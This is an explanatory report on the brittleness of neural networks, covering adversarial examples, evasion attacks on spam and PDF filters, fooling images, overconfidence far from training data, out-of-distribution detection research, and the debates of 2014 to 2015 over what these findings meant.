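# The brittleness of neural networks: unexpected failures and how researchers responded

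## What neural networks are and what researchers expected of them before 2013

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and underlie today's chatbots. A network is brittle if it does well on the usual test but fails after a change that should not matter, such as a faint pattern laid over a photograph or a rewording of a question. Researchers have repeatedly found brittle networks since 2013. This brittleness surprised them because of how they train and test networks and what they believed about networks around 2012.

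### A small image classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained several networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 and 1. One of these networks has two intermediate layers of 100 units each and a final layer of ten units, one for each digit.

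Each unit in the first layer multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a separate number, called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. The second layer does the same with the 100 outputs of the first. The final layer computes ten totals, and a formula called softmax turns them into ten probabilities that sum to 1. The network's answer is the digit with the highest probability. The network has 89,610 adjustable weights and constants, called parameters.

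At the start the parameters are random, so the network's answers are worthless. Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the image shows a 3 and the network gives "3" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "3" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

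The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer then recalculates the gradient and takes another step, many thousands of times. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this practical. It starts at the final layer and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to get the slopes in each layer from those in the layer after it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Szegedy and colleagues trained their digit network with L-BFGS, which also follows the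 gradient but has a more elaborate way of setting each step. The experiments of 2013 relied on the same calculus, but they held the parameters fixed and adjusted the pixels.

### What a test score guarantees

A network with 89,610 parameters might fit its 60,000 training images and be no good on any others. Researchers therefore set some images aside as a test set, train without them, and then count the network's errors on them. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes splitting the data at random, commonly between 60/40 and 90/10, and using the test part only once. The digit network made no errors on its training images but got 164 of MNIST's 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 1.64%.

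Drawing a conclusion about new images from that figure requires the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". It holds when training and test examples all come independently from the same source. Given the assumption, a standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the test score can mislead. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the bound in this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

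true error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The true error is the error rate over the whole source, and n is the number of test images. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term is about 1.4 percentage points, so the digit network's true error is at most about 3%. The formula doesn't depend on how the network works, so the bound would be the same for a lookup table with the same test error.

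That generality is useful, but it also means the guarantee covers very little besides an average. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^1888 possible images of 784 pixels, and almost none of them will ever appear in a random sample. Every test image could have an extremely similar image that the network gets wrong, and the network would keep its score of 1.64% as long as those similar images hardly ever occur by chance.

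The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of the data changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on the security of machine learning, gives the example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". Datasets tend to consist of cleanly presented, typical views, but people take odd pictures with their phones. Inputs may also not be independent of each other. Someone who finds one input that causes a mistake can send it every time, which makes the error rate 100% whatever the test score was.

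The guarantee also requires the network to be fixed before anyone looks at its test results, a condition researchers often broke in practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, repeats the advice that the test set should stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Choosing the best of many models by their test scores invalidates the guarantee, at least in theory.

### The field in 2012

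Four years earlier, neural networks had looked like a dead end. One student, who later recalled the experience in the Understanding AI article, took a course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking they were a backwater. Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier kind of classifier. These classifiers won the first two rounds of an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, in 2010 and 2011.

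In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network later known as AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's answer counted as an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the runner-up. Speech recognition was also improving quickly. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) cites a Microsoft system that cut the word error rate on one benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5%.

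Researchers disagreed about how far this would go. In this report, sceptics are researchers who had said that neural networks trained on data would not learn the concepts a task requires, and believers are those who had said that they would, given enough data, computing power and modest improvements. Because people change their minds, each label refers to what a researcher had said by the date being discussed.

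In November 2012, Hinton told the New York Times that deep learning "scales beautifully" and that one needed only to "keep making it bigger and faster, and it will get better" (Markoff, 2012, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*). Leading AI laboratories have since built their businesses on much the same principle.

A sceptic's own words from that year are harder to find. Blay Whitby came close in the 2012 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide*, which said it was "not yet clear how" one could train a network to deal with "the world" or with any really open-ended set of problems. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore, reproduces the passage. Whitby did not go as far as predicting that networks would fail. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, AlexNet's creators recall a stronger view. They write that most computer vision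 researchers assumed a network could never learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone. They also mention that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks. The rejection suggests that the hostility was real, but the prologue is one side's recollection of the other, written after its approach had won, and it names no one who held the view.

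The systems of 2012 produced impressive results but still made frequent mistakes. AlexNet made five guesses for each photograph, and all five were wrong for more than one photograph in seven. Microsoft's speech software got one word in seven or eight wrong, and the company's research chief called it "still far from perfect". A Google system that sorted pictures into 20,000 categories was right 15.8% of the time, which was a large advance. Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, argues that so few people had taken an interest in inputs designed to cause errors because "mistakes were the rule, not the exception". Errors began to attract attention around 2013, when networks started to match people on several benchmarks. Goodfellow adds that this comparison somewhat overstated the networks' ability, because people are poor at some of the categories. Few people can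 name a dhole, for example, a wild dog that is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The explanation suits object recognition better than it suits digits. In the 1990s LeCun's networks were reading more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. Support vector machines had an error rate of 1.4% on MNIST before deep networks overtook them, and by 2012 the best network had reached 0.27%. In 2011 a network scored 99.46% on German traffic signs, while human participants averaged 98.84%. Errors on these tasks had been rare for some time, and on digits for years, but most image researchers still did not look for tiny changes to an image that would cause them. They probably also saw no reason to think that such changes existed.

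### Spam filters and the tank story

Researchers in computer security had been studying deliberately caused errors since 2004. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject to work on junk email filters by Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards by Lowd and Meek. The filters were linear classifiers. They gave each word a weight and blocked a message if its weights added up to more than a threshold. Suppose "pills" counts +3, "free" +2 and "meeting" −1, and the threshold is 4. A message with the first two words scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 4, so the message gets through, and the reader can still understand the offer. Dalvi, Lowd and their co-authors showed that a few well-chosen changes of this sort could get a message past the filter.

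Spammers similarly misspelled "bad" words and padded messages with "good" ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside an attached image, where a text filter could not read it. When defenders added software to extract text from images, spammers covered the images with random noise. Such tactics break the i.i.d. assumption, because the people who produce the test inputs choose them with the filter in mind. Biggio and Roli complain that later authors who dated the field from 2014 had overlooked ten years of work, including a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The complaint is fair, though the early results on spam concerned simple filters and changes that anyone could see, and did not settle whether deep networks for images had a comparable weakness.

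The other warning was a story about the US army. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the army trained a network to distinguish pictures of woods with partly hidden tanks from pictures of the same woods without tanks. The network also did well on pictures held back from training, but it failed completely on photographs the researchers took later. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The held-out pictures fit the i.i.d. assumption because they came from the same source as the training pictures, but they also had the same difference in weather, so they could not expose the mistake.

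The tank incident probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks*, an independent attempt to find the story's origin, also traces it to the 1992 text, which calls it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold the story in a book that year without the word "legend". The details vary with the teller. In some versions, the photos with tanks are the ones taken on a cloudy day. Marvin Minsky attributed the failure to two rolls of film that had come out at different brightness, while Whitby, who called the story an urban myth, attributed it to the angle of morning and afternoon shadows. A set of slides from a university reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, lists under "Apocrypha" a version in which a network that was supposed to distinguish tanks from trucks learned about parking lots instead.

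The tank story may have grown out of real research. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. He mentioned no failure, and the project's early studies used a filter that removes overall brightness. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described attending a talk about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He wrote that he had objected from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that Fredkin's objection came to be repeated as fact, while secrecy kept the researchers from answering it. This is plausible, but Fredkin did not name the speaker, and the link to Kanal's project is a guess.

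Torralba and Efros found better evidence for the same worry in 2011, when they tested image classifiers across datasets. In one comparison, the accuracy of a support vector machine trained to recognize cars on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on cars from a different dataset. Researchers began to systematically study networks that rely on such accidental cues only later.

### The expectation about small changes

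Neither warning gave anyone a reason to doubt that a good network would treat two nearly identical images alike. Spammers changed words that a reader could see. A network might settle on the wrong criterion, as Whitby suggested, and look for shadows instead of tanks. It would then be wrong about many photographs, but there was still no reason to expect it to give different answers for two photographs that no person could tell apart.

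Proponents of neural networks had taken this point for granted in print. Bengio and colleagues list general assumptions that help a machine to learn, beginning with smoothness: if two inputs x and y are close, then f(x) is generally close to f(y). They call it the "most basic prior" (a prior is an assumption built in before any data arrive). *Deep Learning of Representations* (May 2013) repeats it in nearly the same words. Their list also includes the assumption that different categories tend to lie well apart, with a sparsely populated region between them. If so, turning a typical picture of a dog into a typical picture of an ostrich should take a large change.

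Advocates of deep networks argued that smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs should get similar outputs, did not let a method generalise far enough. A method that relies on smoothness alone fills the gaps between neighbouring training examples, and the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of things that vary, such as viewpoint and lighting. They hoped deep networks would also recognise a familiar object in a view that differs in almost every pixel from anything in the training data. They rarely asked whether the networks could handle the easier case of images very close to one they already classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that researchers had simply assumed this when arguing for depth, and they stated the assumption formally. Given an image x and a small enough distance ε, if a change r is smaller than ε, the network should still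 assign a high probability to the correct label for x + r.

They expected this, they wrote, because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". That is true of the object. Smoothness, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is likewise a property of the function to be learned, meaning the correct assignment of labels to images. To expect the same of the trained network is to assume that its answers match the correct ones, and a good score on an i.i.d. test does not justify assuming this for every nearby image. Hardly anyone had checked whether deep networks were smooth in this way before Szegedy and colleagues reported in late 2013 that they were not.

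## The discoveries of 2013 and 2014: tiny changes and meaningless images

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues discovered a weakness by accident while trying to understand what networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected such a change to affect the background or the shape of the object, where a person could see it, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

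Their paper begins with another result, about how to interpret a network's units. Researchers used to pick a single unit in a later layer and collect the images that raised its output the most. If those images all had a round stroke at the bottom, for example, the unit seemed to be a detector of such strokes. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of all the units in a layer. The images that scored highest on a random mixture had just as much in common, both in networks trained on digits and in AlexNet. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole, though they judged the similarity between images by eye.

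### The search for the smallest change

Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to an image x, and let l be a wrong label. The task is to find the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here m is the number of pixel values, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within the range of a real image. In this form the problem is hard to solve, partly because a label switches abruptly and offers no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore put the loss in its place:

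minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss falls as the network's probability for the wrong label rises, while the other term penalises large changes. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its correct label, and if it is too small, the label switches but the change is bigger than necessary, so the method searches for a value in between. For each value of c, the L-BFGS algorithm minimises the sum of the two terms, using backpropagation to calculate one slope per pixel. Because a neural network's loss has many valleys, the result is an approximation, and a smaller change may exist. The method would find the smallest change exactly if the loss had a single valley.

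Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 made the digit network with two layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.058 is about 15 of 255 grey levels. Random noise did far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times the size of the adversarial change, made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. The errors depended on the direction of the change, which is why neither a random test set nor random noise had exposed the problem.

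Photographs needed even smaller changes, with an average distortion of 0.0065, or less than two grey levels, over 64 images for AlexNet. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the paper's random selection "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Szegedy and colleagues also tested a network with about a billion parameters, trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They added a car classifier to it, and small changes to the images stopped it from recognising cars. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied.

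Small distortions also fooled simple linear classifiers. One with a test error of 7.4% failed completely at a distortion of 0.062. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised the distortion needed for complete failure to 0.14, but it also raised the test error to 20%.

Szegedy and colleagues offered only a tentative guess about the cause, but they calculated how much a small change could grow inside AlexNet. For each of eight layers, they computed an upper bound on how many times the layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11. Because each layer feeds the next, the bounds multiply to allow growth of about 790,000 times, leaving aside the layers that normalise contrast. This large product is inconclusive because real images may never come near the bound, though a small product would have proved that no tiny change could have a large effect.

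They also cut the error of a digit-recognition network with two layers of 100 units from about 1.6% to below 1.2% on ordinary test images by continually mixing new adversarial examples into the training data. The improvement appeared only when they altered the outputs of each layer as well as the pixels.

### Errors that networks share

Because training starts from random parameters, no two runs produce the same network. Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect that the exact pattern of the smallest change that causes an error would be an accident of one run, or might reflect quirks of the particular training images. Either way, the pattern should not cause errors in a network that someone else had trained separately.

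The researchers tested whether the altered images also fooled other networks. Images made against a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in the network with layers of 100 units, although larger random noise caused no errors. The rate was 6.6% in the opposite direction. The tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another is called transfer.

Those networks had all learned from the same images, so the shared errors could still have come from the data. To rule this out, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C have two layers of 100 units, while B has layers of 123 and 456 units. The table gives the error rates on test images that were altered for a network trained on one half and then tested on a network trained on the other.

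| Images altered against | Network tested | Error at smallest change (about 0.06) | Error at enlarged change (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| None (random noise) | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the examples stayed hard for another network, "most surprisingly, when it was trained on a different set of examples". If two networks that share no training images make the same odd mistakes, neither the random starting weights nor the particular training sample can fully explain them. The networks must have learned something in common from digits in general.

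The smallest changes that fooled one network had a modest effect on another, producing two to four times the error rate from noise. Such a change moves an image just past the point where the first network's answer switches, and that point is probably slightly different for another network. When the researchers enlarged the changes, between a fifth and a half of the images fooled a network trained on the other half of the training data. The evidence came from only three small digit-recognition networks, but it suggested that an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

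### The same idea in computer security

Another team had reached that conclusion from a different starting point. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov described a program that detected malicious PDF files with a non-linear support vector machine. Their most aggressive attempt to evade it worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They called this robustness surprising and suggested that a complex non-linear function was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli recall wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack for a non-linear classifier. An attacker can use the gradient to find which features to change, however complicated the function is.

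In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online copy 2017), Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues limited the total change to an input and made the classifier's error as confident as possible within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that would cause an error. Maximizing confidence suits an attacker, who has no reason to keep the change smaller than the limit. In a demonstration on MNIST, the team altered a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine classified it as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one.

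Their main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in each file. Removing a keyword could break the file, so the attack could only add them. Five to ten additions nearly always got a file past a linear support vector machine. Neural networks seemed much safer at first, but only because their output was almost flat for many malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, the attack worked on neural networks too. Researchers later found the same false appearance of safety in many defences and named it gradient masking.

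Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who cannot inspect the classifier. This attacker can collect 100 files, a fifth as many as in the original training set, use the target classifier to label them, and train a substitute on the results. Attacks designed on the substitute worked on the target almost as often as those designed with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer. The substitute was always the same kind of classifier as the target, whereas Szegedy and colleagues also varied the architecture.

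Biggio and Roli describe the two papers as a "parallel discovery", which seems a fair division of the credit. Biggio's team wrote of "evasion", and Szegedy and colleagues coined "adversarial examples". The word "adversarial" was already familiar in the security literature. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, titled their 2004 paper on spam filters *Adversarial classification*. Szegedy and colleagues also showed that the change to a photograph could be imperceptible, which drew far more researchers to the subject.

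### Confident answers to meaningless images

An adversarial example still looks like a real object, but the network mislabels it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that didn't resemble any real object, yet networks classified them with near certainty.

They too had hoped for a different result. They planned to evolve images that a network would assign to a class with high confidence, and they hoped that people would recognise the images too. This was reasonable because people had used a similar method on a website called Picbreeder to breed pictures of recognisable things, choosing the parents of each generation by eye. AlexNet's top prediction for these pictures often fitted the breeder's title.

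Nguyen and colleagues replaced the human judges with a network. Their program keeps the best image so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images, alters the copy at random and runs the network on it. If the network gives the copy a higher probability for any class than it gave that class's current best image, the copy replaces that image. The researchers represented images in two ways. With direct encoding, every pixel starts as random noise and changes independently. With indirect encoding, the program alters a small formula that turns each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Such formulas tend to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

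On MNIST, both encodings quickly produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. Direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the small dataset was the cause, so they switched to a version of AlexNet, which was trained on a far larger one. Here direct encoding mostly failed. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes, some resembling television static, reached at least 99%. Indirect encoding did much better, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to the figure for real photographs.

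Gradient ascent, a more direct method, starts from the average of all ImageNet images plus a little noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of a chosen class. It also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the network assigned to the chosen class with 99.99% confidence.

The evolved images contained features of the classes they were assigned to. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements from such images, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They inferred that networks tend to learn local features more than an object's overall structure, since real photographs rarely show buttons repeated across the whole image. An image can be assigned to a class if it has the features that distinguish that class from the other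 999, even if it lacks the object's other features.

Many of the images also worked on other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting parameters gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved against either one, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on about 20%. Averaging the outputs of three networks did not solve the problem, since after 4,000 generations the program had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

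The obvious remedy was to retrain the network with the fooling images in a class of their own. On MNIST, evolution produced fooling images as successfully as before, even after fifteen rounds of adding new ones and retraining. By then, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence in such images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of images made by formulas, which is easier than learning to detect images that show nothing.

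Nguyen and colleagues suggested a deeper reason. A classifier estimates the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), by dividing the space of possible images among its classes. Real photographs of a class occupy only a small part of its region, and an image far from all of them can still lie deep inside that region. A generative model, which also estimates how probable the image itself is, p(x), might reject such images as too unlikely. In 2014 no generative model could handle ImageNet well enough to test this.

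### Confidence far from the training data

Five years after Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) presented a theorem that supports part of this explanation. It applies to networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit that outputs zero when its total is negative and passes a positive total on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the total for every class is a linear function of the input.

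If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in a single region, because the number of regions is finite. Each class's total then rises or falls at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that region, one class pulls ahead and its lead grows without limit. Softmax turns the lead into a probability, so with two classes a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data.

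The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and recorded the probability it gave its top category for each test image. This averaged 94.9% for photographs from the same source, 80.0% for pictures of house numbers and 82.5% for blurred random noise. These figures are lower than those of Nguyen and colleagues, who searched for the worst cases, but a network with no basis for choosing among ten categories should give each about 10%. When Hein and colleagues searched for the worst cases near the noise images, they too reached 100%.

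To fix this, they trained the network to spread its probabilities evenly on noise, including the worst input near each noise image. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other categories, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. The training helped only with images that looked very different from the familiar ones.

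### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the broader effort to recognise unfamiliar inputs so that a system can decline to classify them. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that rejects an input if the network's highest probability is too low. Other detectors measure how far a late layer's outputs are from its outputs for the training images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a shared benchmark, includes results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet.

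Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. On Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the simple baseline wrongly accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. Easy cases like this are now nearly solved. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier, and the best wrongly accepted only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs.

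Images that resemble the familiar classes remain difficult. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". The same classifier, with its best detector, wrongly accepted 65.0% of these pictures. Larger models did only a little better. A network with 26 million parameters accepted 80.2%, and one with 6.7 billion accepted 64.4%. The best result, about 51%, came from a model that compares images with text. The researchers gave it the names of the ImageNet classes and a long list of similar things suggested by a language model. When they replaced that list with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the rate fell to 6.0%. The model's features were therefore good enough to tell the objects apart, and the difficulty was knowing in advance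 which unfamiliar objects might appear.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil are more optimistic about scale in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026). They detected unfamiliar images using the features of large pretrained models, without further training or labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, their detector ranked a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one 94.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As the models grew, simple and complex detectors performed almost equally well. But a model pretrained on a vast image collection was probably trained on plenty of both sets, so the "unfamiliar" objects may be new only to the detector. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, detectors built on the pretrained model CLIP generally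 did worse than specialised ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that very large models can still be confidently wrong outside their training data. It describes detectors for text too, including one that compares a language model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's probabilities show how sure it is about which of its labels to choose, and its features show what helps to separate those labels. Neither necessarily shows whether the input belongs to any of the classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a feature-based detector scored only 53.7% at telling dogs from the familiar images, where guessing gives 50%, because the network had never needed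 the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. Conversely, an ordinary ImageNet photograph with several objects can look unfamiliar because more than one label fits. Li and colleagues agree that larger models learn more of the relevant features, but they found that performance on difficult cases improved extremely slowly, which is closer to the figures of Rozumnyi and colleagues than to the optimistic reading.

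Researchers also tested Nguyen and colleagues' hope that generative models could detect unfamiliar images. These models now handle complex images well, but they do not detect unfamiliar ones reliably. In one experiment, detection steadily improved as a generative model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data less well. Li and colleagues explain that p(x), the probability a model assigns to an input x, is not enough on its own. Detection requires knowing whether x is more probable under some other source than under the familiar one, and a model of the familiar source is not enough to determine this.

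Some of the progress on benchmarks is also an artefact of how researchers test detectors. Researchers fit many detectors on examples of unfamiliar images, then test them on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, instead tested such detectors on collections not used in the fitting. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the score of one detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a simple score that needs no fitting. The detector had learned to recognise a particular collection, much as the retrained network of 2014 had learned the look of evolved images. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate the scores, but fitting any of the more flexible methods they tried did.

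## The first arguments over what the discoveries meant, 2014 to 2019

In June 2014 the data science site KDnuggets published *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, an article on the findings of Szegedy and colleagues by Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University. Bi called the invisible changes "a remarkable finding" and thought it even more surprising that the same change could fool a second network. Bi imagined such blind spots in security devices and banking systems, and asked whether the human brain might have them too.

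After Nguyen and colleagues published their meaningless images, Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, replied in KDnuggets with *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*. He argued that nearly all machine learning has the same problem. A simple linear classifier with thousands of inputs will change its answer if one of them is set to an extreme value, and a decision tree may do so if a single yes-or-no input flips. Lipton explained the meaningless images much as Nguyen and colleagues had, by noting that only a small part of all possible images is recognisable. He thought the results were shocking only to people who expected networks to have "human-like cognition".

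The comparison is incomplete, as Lipton partly acknowledged. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an attacker can't fool an image classifier by setting one pixel to a million. Lipton showed that other methods can fail, but did not explain why changes too small to see are enough to fool an image classifier. He also doubted that attackers would often have the access they need, since a spammer can't inspect Google's filter. That objection was already weak, because both 2013 teams had fooled models with examples made using a different model.

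### Shalizi's reading group

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the paper by Szegedy and colleagues to a reading group on 13 November 2014. Shalizi's slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, offer a speculative explanation under the heading "be careful what you wish for". The slides argue that even ten million training images leave big gaps around each image, and that errors in these gaps hardly affect the average error, which is what training reduces, so a network that changes its answer there "is doing exactly what it's designed to do".

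This fits the narrow guarantee of an i.i.d. test. It explains why training allows such errors, but not why they lie close to almost every image or why separately trained networks share them. David Choi, a member of the audience, suggested a geometric reason. In a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume is close to its surface. For a ball in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel in an MNIST digit, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99.9% of the volume. Most images might therefore be close to a boundary between classes, however that boundary was produced.

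If so, other classifiers should fail too, and Shalizi wrote that someone should try the attack on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment the year before. The slides also include a proposed experiment to find out what adversarial examples for people would look like, and a question about whether training on adversarial examples removes the errors or just moves them.

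### Goodfellow's eight misconceptions

Lipton's article led to a discussion with Yoshua Bengio and Goodfellow in the comments, and the site's editor asked Goodfellow to expand on his points. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* (2015) answered eight "myths".

The first argument was that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice. Goodfellow agreed that they rarely arise naturally, but pointed out that spammers have good reason to create them. He added that training on them also makes a network more accurate on ordinary inputs, but he based this general claim on narrow evidence, a record result on MNIST.

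He also denied that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods. His group had fooled every kind of model it tried, including nearest neighbour, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) confirmed that the problem is general. They altered images of digits to fool one type of model, then tested several types on the altered images. A neural network made the fewest errors, between 0.8% and 38.3% depending on which model the images were made to fool, and a decision tree made the most, between 47.2% and 89.3%. The ranking changed when the attacker used the same type of model as the target but trained it on different images. At least 49% of the altered images then transferred between neural networks, while support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbour were all fooled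 somewhat less often. Neural networks are therefore not uniquely vulnerable, and whether they are more or less vulnerable than other models depends on the attack.

The third myth was that adversarial examples were caused by the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow thought the networks were too linear, and his claim became one of several competing explanations.

The fourth claim was that adversarial examples occupy small pockets and are hard to find. Goodfellow answered that networks misclassify most arbitrary points, and that one network had labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses. His answer doesn't distinguish between images far from real ones and images close to them. The measurements by Hein and colleagues support it for images far from real ones. Close to a real image, random noise seldom causes errors, so the misclassified images there must take up little space.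 In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) described adversarial examples as "bubbles" or "tubes" of wrong labels that run through the space of images and pass near most examples. On this account, the pockets are small but an optimiser finds them easily.

Some people thought the best remedy was to detect adversarial examples and refuse to process them. Goodfellow objected that an attacker still gains if the system refuses an input, and that a correct answer is possible because people can give one. Lu and colleagues later cited "fair evidence" that adversarial examples are hard to tell from ordinary ones, which gave another reason to doubt this remedy.

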